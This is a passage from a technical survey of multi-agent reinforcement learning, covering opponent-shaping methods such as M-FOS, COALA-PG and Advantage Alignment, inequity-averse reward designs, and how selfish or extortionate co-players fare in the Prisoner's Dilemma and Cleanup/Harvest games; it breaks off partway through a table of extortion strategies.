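LOLA accounts for only one step of the co-player's learning. Lu and colleagues' Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) covers much more of it by treating the learning process as a game, called the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a whole episode of the ordinary game. The state consists of both players' policies, the agent's move is to choose its policy for the next episode, and its reward is what it receives in that episode. Between episodes, the co-player learns as it normally would. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train the agent to maximise its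 total reward over, for example, 100 episodes. The agent needs no formula for how the co-player learns because it observes the results.

Against naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learner averaged −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between extortion and outright defection. The learner's updates were too small to keep up, and it earned less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against a co-player that could see M-FOS's next policy and compute a best response. M-FOS still earned −0.71, with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion.

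M-FOS can even exploit LOLA. Foerster and colleagues had tested a shaper designed to anticipate LOLA's own update, but it earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents earned against each other. They warned that a wider search might find something better. M-FOS did better when trained with a genetic algorithm, earning −0.73 and leaving LOLA with −2.09. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, both sides earned about −1.

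Two M-FOS agents, however, learned to cooperate. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The final policies were mostly tit-for-tat and earned −1.01. In Coins, M-FOS scored 20.56 against itself and 44.26 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the same split, in which agents that maximize their own reward commonly learn to exploit when trained against naive learners and to reciprocate when trained against other shapers.

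### How extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain this split by examining what happens when two extortioners meet. If two copies of the agent that returns six in ten cooperative moves and never forgives a defection play each other, cooperation dies out, because each answers only some of the other's cooperation. But each still reciprocates enough to reward cooperation. An extra cooperative move lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and brings back 1.2 on average, so a selfish learner does better by cooperating more. As each agent becomes more generous, the other has even more reason to do the same.

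Shapers need to train with both naive learners and other shapers to learn to cooperate with one another. In Meulemans and colleagues' simulations, agents trained on this mixture learned to do so even when they started as pure defectors. Naive learners made extortion more profitable than defection, and once agents were extorting, the presence of other shapers made it profitable to switch to cooperation. Groups made up only of shapers stayed in mutual defection. These agents updated their policies too rarely to see one another learn, so they got no evidence that reciprocity would change a co-player's behaviour.

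LOLA combines the two influences differently. It simulates a naive learner that starts from the real co-player's current policy. After one or two simulated steps, that learner still resembles the real co-player, which is itself an extortioner. After many steps it no longer does, and only the incentive to extort remains. Agents that looked many steps ahead did better when Meulemans and colleagues added back a term for playing against the co-player's current policy.

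### Assigning credit across a co-player's learning

M-FOS uses one network to choose policies between episodes and another to play the game. SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), simplifies this to a single network whose memory carries over between episodes, so it can track how the co-player is changing while it plays. SHAPER learns through evolution strategies, which try random variations of the network and keep what works. This avoids calculating a gradient but uses experience less efficiently.

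Meulemans and colleagues kept the single network and derived a gradient for it, in a method called COALA-PG. The difficulty is that learning programs usually update from a batch of games played in parallel. If the batch contains B games, a single action has only about 1/B of the influence on the co-player's next update, but that update then affects all B games. COALA-PG therefore gives each action the credit

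(1/B) × (rewards in the rest of this episode of the same game + rewards in later episodes of all B games)

and sums the resulting updates over the batch rather than averaging them, since averaging would make the influence on the co-player vanish in a large batch. M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight, so the benefits of shaping tend to get lost.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG among naive learners and other shapers learned to extort the naive learners and cooperate with the other shapers, without being told which kind they were facing. Agents with the same network trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting against each other. Lu and colleagues had obtained cooperation with M-FOS using simple policies and exactly calculated returns, so the rule seems to fail when agents must learn from noisy experience.

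In CleanUp-Lite, COALA-PG agents taught naive learners to zap less often and to do more of the cleaning than the shapers did. The naive learners still earned more than against agents trained by the other methods, because the river stayed cleaner and more apples grew. Shapers paired with each other divided the cleaning more fairly.

### Advantage Alignment

The methods so far either predict a co-player's updates or observe them over many episodes. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues use a simpler method in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They assume that a co-player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's Q-value and β sets how strongly the co-player favours higher-valued actions. The agent's policy affects those Q-values, so the agent can influence the co-player's choices through them.

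The method uses advantages. A player's advantage at a given step is the Q-value of what just happened minus the return the player expected in that state, so it is positive when things went better than expected. Ordinary policy learning makes an action more likely when the agent's advantage A¹ is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ with

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

where t is the current step, γ is the discount factor and A² is the co-player's advantage. The sum in brackets records how well the game has gone for the agent up to now. If it has gone well, the agent becomes more likely to take actions that benefit the co-player. If it has gone badly, the agent becomes more likely to take actions that hurt the co-player. Nothing in the formula mentions reciprocity, but it rewards a co-player for having been good to the agent.

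Duque and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the policies are parametrised, LOLA's shaping term, like Advantage Alignment's, is built from products of the two players' advantages. Advantage Alignment therefore does much the same thing more simply, without any imagined updates. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it produced policies close to tit-for-tat. In Coins, its agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with an agent that always cooperated, and an agent that always defected couldn't exploit them.

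The largest test was Commons Harvest Open, a seven-player relative of Harvest. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two greedy players. On a scale where 0 is a random agent's score and 1 is a strong selfish learner's, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and the best other method averaged 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten trained agents, so a typical training run may do worse.

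With more than two players, the formula adds up all the co-players' advantages, as Duque, Ciuca and colleagues show in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026). They applied it to a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change. The simulation was barely a social dilemma until they made that spending 70 times as effective. In that version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, including PPO agents with added incentives to invest responsibly.

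### Adapting within a single game

Meulemans and colleagues needed naive learners in the training group. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, several of them from the same team, ask whether naive learners are necessary. Their agents are sequence models, networks that choose each move using the whole history of the game. Such a model can infer during a game what kind of co-player it faces and adapt its behaviour, even though its parameters stay fixed until the game ends. If a co-player can influence this adaptation, called in-context learning, no separate naive learner is needed.

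The agents played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma per game. The payoffs were Foerster and colleagues' with 2 added to each, so mutual cooperation gave 1 and mutual defection 0. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player whose behaviour followed five randomly chosen probabilities, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told whom they were playing.

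Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. A2C is a standard algorithm that treats other players as part of the environment. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the moves, observations and rewards in a game. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its predicted behaviour towards moves that lead to higher rewards. It then retrains the network on the games it has played. Neither method contains a rule for how a co-player learns, and both led to cooperation between learning agents in the mixed group.

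Two further experiments each removed part of the design. In the first, agents received either a description of the fixed player's policy or a signal that the co-player was another learner at the start of the game. In the second, they trained only against another learning agent. Both changes led to mutual defection. Weis and colleagues conclude that agents cooperate only if they have to work out during the game whom they are playing. For PPI, the second experiment also replaced the games used to pretrain the network with random sequences of moves, which could have contributed to the failure. But A2C, which had no such pretraining, also ended in mutual defection, so the loss of varied co-players is the likelier cause.

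The proposed explanation has a chain of steps, which the researchers tested one at a time:

1. They trained a PPI agent only against fixed players. When it met particular strategies afterwards, it moved towards the best response within a single game.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, offering just enough cooperation to draw the frozen agent into cooperating on worse terms. It earned about 0.9 per round, a little less than mutual cooperation would have paid, but took the larger share.
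3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during the game, and updates between games reinforced the change until both cooperated.

In the mixed group, the fixed players give agents a reason to keep adapting. This leaves the agents open to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion pushes them towards cooperation. Games from early in training fit this account. Agents tried to extort each other in the early rounds and cooperated more later, but they mostly defected against fixed players once they had identified them as players that didn't reciprocate.

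The evidence is weaker for A2C than for PPI. A2C agents also adapted to fixed players, and a new agent earned about 1.25 per round by exploiting a frozen one. However, its play was irregular and looked less like ordinary extortion. In the third step, pairs of A2C extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. Weis and colleagues attribute these relapses to unstable training. They suggest that the same process could produce cooperation among foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI agents, which already learn in context and train on varied behaviour. This remains a conjecture, because their experiments used much smaller networks in one two-player game.

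### What each method must know about its co-player

Shaping methods differ greatly in how much information they need. The table draws on the comparison by Lee, Wang and colleagues in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026).

| Method | Information about the co-player | Assumption about how it behaves or learns |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its policy parameters, or a model fitted to its moves, and its payoffs | It takes naive gradient steps of a known size |
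| Advantage Alignment | Its rewards, from which the agent learns to estimate its advantages | It favours actions with higher Q-values |
| M-FOS | Its policy in simple matrix games; the state of play and both players' rewards in Coins | None built in, but the agent trains against learning co-players |
| SHAPER and COALA-PG | What the agent observes over many episodes | None built in, but the agent trains against learning co-players |
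| In-context inference | What the agent observes during the current game | None built in, but the agent trains against varied co-players |

Access to the other agent's rewards can be an advantage. When Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment on a bargaining game, they made both players' valuations public because otherwise their agents would have had an unfair edge over PPO.

The methods lower in the table need less information during play because they learned about co-players during training. Lee and colleagues point out that M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG store what they learn in a network that designers must retrain for each game. Their method, DUOS, instead learns a separate rule for updating a policy. After training, this rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs.

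## Fixed prosocial preferences: inequity aversion

A designer can also add a penalty for unequal results to the agent's training reward, rather than try to influence the co-player. The agent then trains like any selfish learner and doesn't need a rule for retaliating or a way to predict how its co-players learn.

### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

The standard formula comes from a 1999 economics paper, Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. Fehr and Schmidt showed that a single assumption, that some people care about equity, could explain several puzzling findings. People exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets but not when they bargain one to one. They free-ride when they can, yet sustain cooperation when they can punish free-riders, even though punishing costs them money.

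In a game with N players, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the player's own payoff and the sums run over the other players. The α term, or envy term, is a penalty for being behind, and the β term, or guilt term, is a penalty for being ahead. (Envy and guilt are only nicknames for the two parts of the formula.) Fehr and Schmidt argue that α is larger than β, because most people mind being behind more than being ahead, though Hughes and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed.

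The table applies the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma. For comparison, the last column shows an agent that adds w times its co-player's payoff to its own.

| Outcome | Payoffs (agent, co-player) | Inequity-averse agent | Agent with plain weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 + 3w |
| Only the agent defects | 5, 0 | 5 − 5β | 5 |
| Only the co-player defects | 0, 5 | −5α | 5w |
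| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + w |

Against a cooperator, the inequity-averse agent gets a utility of 3 from cooperating and 5 − 5β from defecting, so it cooperates if β is at least 0.4. Against a defector, it gets −5α from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever its weights are. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) derives both results for any Prisoner's Dilemma and gives the general threshold for β as (T − R)/(T − S).

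The agent's weights are fixed, but its behaviour still depends on what it expects others to do. Two agents with β above 0.4 have two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, where selfish players had only the second. If an agent thinks its co-player will cooperate with probability q, it does best to cooperate when

q(5β − 2) ≥ (1 − q)(1 + 5α)

With β = 0.6 and no envy, q has to be at least 1/2. Raising α to 1 raises that minimum to 6/7, because envy makes being exploited worse. Guilt therefore makes cooperation possible in a single round, although it is harder to start when players are also envious.

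The agent with a plain weight, by contrast, cooperates with a cooperator if w is at least 2/3, which is (T − R)/(R − S), and with a defector if w is at least 1/4, which is (P − S)/(T − P). Once w reaches 2/3, cooperation is dominant, so the agent cooperates whatever its co-player does. Between 1/4 and 2/3 the agent does the reverse of tit-for-tat, cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators. This is because cooperating with a defector raises the defector's payoff from 1 to 5 while the agent gives up 1 point, whereas cooperating with a cooperator raises the cooperator's payoff only from 0 to 3 while the agent gives up 2.

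### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares final payoffs, but in Cleanup or Harvest rewards arrive one apple at a time. If two players ate equally often but never at the same step, a step-by-step comparison would make each of them look unfairly treated half the time. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade. Player j's total, or trace, at step t is

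eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old rewards fade. The agent learns from its own reward at that step minus penalties based on the traces:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (α/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (β/(N − 1)) Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

Each agent can also see everyone's trace at every step.

Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β can't be compared directly with the threshold of 0.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because there the agent is penalized for being ahead only once, while in a Markov game it is penalized at every step until the lead fades. An apple adds 1 to the agent's trace when the agent eats it, γλ a step later, (γλ)² a step after that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − γλ). For an agent that stays ahead of everyone, each extra apple therefore adds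 a total guilt penalty of about β/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the values that *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses, this penalty is about 0.46, nearly half the apple's reward.

A given β has a stronger effect when the traces fade more slowly. If γλ were 0.95, a β of 0.05 would cancel the whole value of an apple for an agent that was already ahead, and with any higher β the agent would do better not to eat it. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had this problem when they retrained Hughes and colleagues' agent with a different learning algorithm. The agents stopped eating apples when the penalty for being ahead was strong, so the researchers had to use a weak one.

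### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately in groups of five. In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples than selfish agents did. A guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others to eat, and it can discover this quickly by trial and error. Envy didn't help. An envious agent can fine a player who stays in the apple field, but the fine doesn't make cleaning itself more attractive.

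In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, even when the whole group had it. Whether an agent is ahead at a given moment depends heavily on which apples are nearby, so the penalty is a noisy signal of whether it is overharvesting. Envy worked much better, and one envious agent in a group of five was enough. With α = 5 and four other players, each point by which another player leads reduces the envious agent's reward by 1.25 per step. Since issuing a fine reduces its reward by just 1 point, it can be worth fining a player who is only slightly ahead. The envious agent fined the others while they were overharvesting, and they learned to hold back.

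Hughes and colleagues describe this cooperation as grossly inefficient, because the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. The apples lasted longer and the players ate more of them, but their total score rose by much less than their harvest did. Hughes and colleagues note that people also lose a lot of reward to punishment in laboratory games with costly punishment.

A simple model in the same paper helps to explain why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d larger than c, and that x of the N players cooperate. In a large group, a defector is ahead of the average by (d − c)x/N. If b is the weight on being ahead of the average, guilt lowers the defector's utility to

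d − b(d − c)x/N

This falls below c only when bx/N exceeds 1, so the share of cooperators must exceed 1/b. A guilty agent surrounded by defectors isn't ahead of anyone and has no reason to stop defecting. The model also requires b > 1. Hashidate's version of the one-shot utility keeps β below 1, because a player with a higher β would throw away its own points to stop being ahead. A lasting trace, however, can push the accumulated weight above 1.

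Hughes and colleagues use this to explain the difference between the games. In Cleanup, several agents learn to cooperate early on, as they must for guilt to work. In Harvest, agents learn to defect first, so an envious agent has defectors to fine. The model does not show that agents will learn to aim their fines at defectors, and Hughes and colleagues say their argument for envy assumes this.

### Learning from delayed consequences

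A selfish agent in Harvest would do better in the long run if everyone ate more slowly, but it has trouble learning this. The reward for eating an apple comes at once, while the resulting harm, a barer field, comes hundreds of steps later, after many other actions by five players. Hughes and colleagues think inequity aversion helps mainly by giving the agent an early warning. Guilt penalises an agent soon after it pulls ahead, and envy leads others to fine it at about the same time, so the agent doesn't have to learn how eating an apple now leads to a shortage much later.

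To test this, they delivered the penalties late. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. This is good evidence that timing is essential, because a delay should have mattered less if inequity aversion worked only by changing an agent's total reward over a game. The change in total reward may still matter, though, because agents find it harder to learn from any penalty that arrives late.

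Hughes and colleagues claim three advantages for their approach: it helps with delayed consequences, it needs no model of the co-players, and it extends easily to large groups and complicated games. Unlike an amTFT agent, an inequity-averse agent trains only one policy and compares running totals, which is no harder with five players than with two. Hughes and colleagues also prefer their approach to rewarding every agent for the group's total. Under a shared reward, most of what an agent receives does not depend on its own actions, and this problem gets worse as the group grows.

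The retest by Mohamed and colleagues supports part of this case. They used PPO instead of A3C and ran each method eight times, on random seeds they had not used to tune it. In five-player Clean Up, inequity-averse agents earned a total of 964 points per game, compared with 248 for plain PPO, and the poorest agent earned 96 instead of 5. But cooperation weakened in a larger group, even if the calculation extends easily to one. Seven inequity-averse agents earned a total of only 345, compared with 820 for three, although more agents were available to clean.

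Their results in a seven-player Commons Harvest, with the same fines as Harvest, were much worse. Plain PPO earned 211 points per game, while inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935, a total that only fines could produce. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or kept firing at one another. The average has a margin of error of more than 4,500 points, so a few disastrous runs may account for most of it. Even so, it shows a danger in relying on envy. An envious agent that has just lost 50 points is far behind everyone else and has a strong reason to fire back, whereas Hughes and colleagues' single envious agent had no other envious agents to fight.

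Hughes and colleagues list weaknesses in their approach. Guilty agents are exploitable, so the whole group has to be guilty. The agents respond to results rather than predictions, so chance can mislead them, as it misled the agents that monitored their own score in Risky Pong. The designer also has to decide which agents should have which preference, and this choice matters most when the players are in unequal positions.

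### Players in unequal positions

An inequity-averse agent treats a difference in rewards as a sign that somebody is taking too much. This is reasonable when the players are interchangeable, but one player may earn more because its position is better. Demir and colleagues argue that, in that case, equalising raw rewards can encourage the defection it is supposed to prevent.

In their example, one of two prisoners has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The table shows the payoffs as years in prison, with the first-time offender's first.

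| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First-time offender cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First-time offender defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

For each prisoner this is still an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma in years served, since defecting always saves a year. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, however, the two behave differently. The repeat offender is behind in all four outcomes, so it never feels guilt, however large its β. It does feel envy, which gives it another reason to defect, since defecting against a cooperator narrows the gap from five years to two. Defection is therefore dominant. The first-time offender is ahead in all four outcomes. Cooperating adds a year to its sentence but narrows the gap by three, so with a β above 1/3 it cooperates whatever the other does. Although both players have the same strong aversion to inequality, one always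 exploits the other, and they serve eight years in total instead of the seven they would serve if both cooperated.

Demir and colleagues propose three corrections. The first measures each agent against its own range. If eᵢ is the agent's trace and eᵢ(min) and eᵢ(max) are the lowest and highest values it has had so far, the agents compare

(eᵢ − eᵢ(min)) / (eᵢ(max) − eᵢ(min))

which always lies between 0 and 1. Rescaling the prisoners' payoffs in the same way gives both of them 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. The game becomes symmetric again, and guilt can do its work for both players. The second correction multiplies an agent's α and β by a personal factor, so that agents with more influence over the game have stronger social preferences. The third removes the need to see everyone's rewards all the time. Agents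 keep track of how the players in view are doing and learn about the rest from the estimates of those nearby.

They tested the corrections together in Coins with two agents and in Harvest with ten. In one version of Coins, one agent earned 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5, and the higher earner lost 3 points instead of 1 when the other agent took one of its coins. Selfish learners took every coin they could. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though less from the higher earner. With the corrections, both agents learned to collect only their own coins. In Harvest, half the agents earned three times as much per apple as the rest. Ordinary inequity aversion failed there because the low earners' envy penalty was so large that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With the corrections, both kinds of agent harvested sustainably and zapped each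 other less.

Similar improvements appeared when the agents had equal rewards but unequal abilities, such as a wider beam in Harvest. Because Demir and colleagues tested the three corrections as a package, it is hard to say how much each contributed. They also had to set the personal factors by hand. Another weakness is that the rescaling is based on what an agent has earned so far. An agent that others have kept poor throughout a game has a low maximum, so it can appear to be doing as well as it could.

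### Combining altruism with fairness

An inequity-averse agent cares about others' payoffs only in comparison with its own. If another player is already ahead, the agent gains nothing when that player does better still, and if it has any envy it loses. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, add a direct concern for how much others get. For two players, their utility is

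u = (s R₁^ρ + (1 − s) R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R₁ is the agent's own return and R₂ the co-player's. The weight s sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how much it minds inequality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum, like the plain weight w. As ρ falls, the smaller of the two returns counts for more. The agents apply the formula to future returns, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents compare what players have already received.

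In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the weight s = 0.3 that Wei and colleagues used, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to the agent and mutual defection 1, whatever the value of ρ. Exploiting a cooperator is always worth less than 3, so the agent cooperates with cooperators. Being exploited is worth 3.5 at ρ = 1 and about 2.8 at ρ = 0.6, which is more than mutual defection, so the agent also cooperates with defectors. At ρ = 0.2 being exploited is worth only 0.84, so the agent defects against defectors. A lower ρ, meaning a stronger taste for equality, therefore turns unconditional cooperation into the conditional cooperation that the Fehr–Schmidt utility produces.

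In a two-player Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed, both agents with the combined preference cleaned regularly in nine of ten training runs. Inequity-averse pairs did so in two. Selfish pairs and pairs rewarded for the group's average never did, because one agent always cleaned while the other ate. Total reward per step was 0.31 with the combined preference, 0.18 with the shared reward, 0.14 with inequity aversion and 0.12 with selfishness. The combined preference had a smaller lead when cleaning always worked. Both agents then cleaned in six runs, compared with three for inequity aversion.

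Wei and colleagues also varied the two parts of the preference separately. More altruism made the agents clean more, but extreme altruism left both the work and the rewards very unequal. More fairness hardly changed total cleaning but divided it more evenly. In Harvest, altruism prevented overharvesting, while fairness did little because agents can overharvest together quite equally.

Most of these experiments had only two players, and the Harvest comparison used a single random seed. In that comparison, inequity aversion scored 0.43 and selfish agents scored 0.49, which is further evidence that inequity aversion's success in Harvest depends on the set-up. The agents with the combined preference also rarely punished free-riders, a limitation Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

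### Preferences without access to others' rewards

All these preferences require the agent to know what other players earn. In a simulation the designer can supply the numbers, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that rival manufacturers of self-driving cars, for example, have no reason to share their cars' rewards. In their method, each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same model to other agents. If it has learned that eating an apple earns 1 point, it estimates that another agent earns 1 point for eating one. These estimates replace the true rewards in the traces, and the rest of the preference stays the same.

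A trace counts only past rewards, so an agent that has been cleaning the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it. To correct for this, the inequity-averse version adds an estimate of what it would earn from now on in the other agent's position.

In five-player Clean Up, these agents together earned 1,353 points per game, compared with 964 for inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards. The poorest agent earned 252 instead of 96. Looking ahead seems to explain the improvement, since adding it about doubled the total. Agents with a simpler concern for others, which saw the true rewards and benefited whenever the others did well, earned slightly more in total, 1,530 points, but their poorest member earned nothing. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning while the rest ate the apples. Among the inequity-averse agents that looked ahead, each did roughly a fifth of the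 cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples.

The method still requires each agent to receive every other agent's observations and actions during training, and its estimates are accurate only if all the agents value the same things. When two of the five agents earned 2 points per apple instead of 1, the estimates still led to a more equal division than the true rewards did, but the high earners ate about as many apples as everyone else and so finished with about twice the return. In Commons Harvest, the new inequity-averse agents avoided the old ones' disastrous results but earned only 271 points, not much more than plain PPO's 211, and the poorest agent got almost nothing.

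Inequity aversion also broke down in Clean Up when each agent could see only the area around it. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, but forecasting future rewards now did harm. An agent judged another's prospects from a small view of a different part of the map, so it reacted to inequities that did not exist. Removing the forecast restored some of the cooperation, and adding it to agents that knew the true rewards destroyed their cooperation too.

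## Which agents selfish co-players can exploit

### Ten rounds against a constant defector

The simplest selfish co-player always defects. The table shows how several agents fare against it in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| Agent | Rounds in which it cooperates | Agent's total | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 0 | 50 |
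| Inequity-averse, always expecting cooperation | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| amTFT with two-round punishments | 4 | 6 | 26 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 9 | 14 |
| Inequity-averse, expecting defection | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each round of cooperation lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the defector's by 4, so an agent that cooperates k times finishes with 10 − k points and the defector with 10 + 4k. The amTFT agent here judges every move correctly and punishes for two rounds, the length it needs at δ = 0.8. It then cooperates again in rounds 4, 7 and 10.

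Inequity aversion appears twice because the agent's behaviour depends on what it expects. A correct expectation protects it completely, but if it has β above 0.4 and wrongly keeps expecting cooperation, it does as badly as an unconditional cooperator. Tit-for-tat doesn't need to predict what its co-player will do, but it loses 1 point finding out that a co-player defects. Expecting defection can also lose points, since two inequity-averse agents that do so earn 10 each, while two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each.

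Testing an agent against a constant defector only shows how much it loses to a player that can't be deterred. A selfish co-player free to choose its strategy would do better against tit-for-tat by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, which earns 32 points instead of the 14 from constant defection. Against an unconditional cooperator, it can't do better than constant defection. Similarly, amTFT lost 14 points a game to a defector in Coins but still made cooperation the better choice for its co-player.

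### Guilt without envy

Hughes and colleagues infer that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" because guilt produced cooperation only when the whole group had it. They report no match between a guilty agent and a selfish one that would show how much each earned. Free-riders may have benefited from guilty agents that kept cleaning, which would be exploitation. But the guilty agents may also have given up cleaning once free-riders surrounded them, as agents do in the paper's own model of guilt, which would have left nobody to exploit.

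Guilt can still leave an agent open to exploitation in a group, because the Fehr–Schmidt formula compares the agent with each of the others separately. Suppose a guilty agent in Cleanup is ahead of three hard-working cleaners and behind one free-rider. The free-rider's lead doesn't cancel the penalty for being ahead of the cleaners. The agent can reduce that penalty by cleaning, but the free-rider can eat the apples that grow as a result. If the agent learned to clean among other guilty agents and its policy was then frozen, it may also keep cleaning beside a new free-rider, because it never met one in training.

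Envy takes effect exactly when someone is exploiting the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that feels guilt but not envy gains 1 point of utility when it stops cooperating with a defector. With envy it gains 1 + 5α, because it also escapes the penalty for being 5 points behind. In games that allow fines, such as Harvest, envy also motivates the agent to punish.

Hughes and colleagues offer two reasons why those fines might fall mainly on defectors. In Harvest, avoiding the agent that issues fines may itself mean taking fewer apples. Envious agents also have a motive not to fine one another, since the target may fine them back. An envious agent may still fine a player that is ahead only through luck.

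### The same agent with and without retaliation

Morri and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they tested one learning method with and without the ability to retaliate. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), gives an agent concern for its co-player without showing it the co-player's rewards. The agent learns a Q-function for itself and a model that predicts how the co-player will respond to each of its moves. It then evaluates a move as

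Q(own move, predicted reply) + w × Q(predicted reply, own move)

The second term is the agent's estimate of what the co-player will get, which it makes by calculating what it would get itself in the co-player's position. The paper's Prisoner's Dilemma sets the temptation payoff at 4 instead of 5. If w is 1 and only one round counts, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 4, and against a defector, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 2. The agent therefore cooperates whatever it predicts the co-player will do.

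Changing the plus sign to a minus gives a second policy that tries to lower the co-player's reward. The retaliating version of RQA learns both policies and switches between them much as amTFT does, except that every punishment lasts a fixed number of steps. Its running total records the agent's losses instead of the co-player's gains, so computing it doesn't require the co-player's rewards. A loss is how much worse the co-player's move was for the agent than the move the agent would have made in the co-player's place.

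Morri and colleagues paired both versions with a selfish PPO learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. By the end of training, the always-cooperative agent earned 0.7 points a round and PPO earned 3.7, so PPO was defecting in roughly three rounds out of four. When the agent could retaliate, the two together earned 5.99 points out of a possible 6. A round in which only one player defects yields 4 points between them, so exploitation must have been rare. The result was the same whether the agent had learned its two policies beforehand or was still learning them while it played PPO.

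The pattern held in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, each player gets that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2. The always-cooperative agent earned 4.9 against PPO, which earned 8.5. When the agent could retaliate instead of always cooperating, the pair earned a combined 19.3 of a possible 20 if it had learned its policies beforehand, and 16.8 if it learned them during play. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14, with results varying widely between runs.

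In CleanUp-Lite, by contrast, the always-cooperative agent and PPO had a higher average joint score than the retaliating agent and PPO, 18 ± 5 against 16 ± 2. The ranges overlap and come from only five runs, so they don't show which version is better. PPO cleaned slightly more dirt when its partner could retaliate, 189 patches instead of 160, but the retaliating agent also attempted about twice as many zaps during training. A frozen player can't clean, so punishing a free-rider in this game also delays the cleaning that the punisher wants done.

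The comparison in the Prisoner's Dilemma is good evidence that retaliation can turn a selfish learner from exploitation to cooperation, since little else differed between the two agents. It is weaker evidence about inequity aversion, because the always-cooperative version adds an estimate of the co-player's reward to its own, like an agent with the plain weight w, and has no penalty for earning less than the co-player. An inequity-averse agent that could see PPO's defections might have stopped cooperating.

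### Extortion

Press and Dyson's extortioners can keep most of the gain from cooperation while remembering only the last round. One such strategy earns three times its co-player's surplus, meaning the points a player earns above the 1 point from mutual defection.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Its surplus minus three times the co-player's |
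|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

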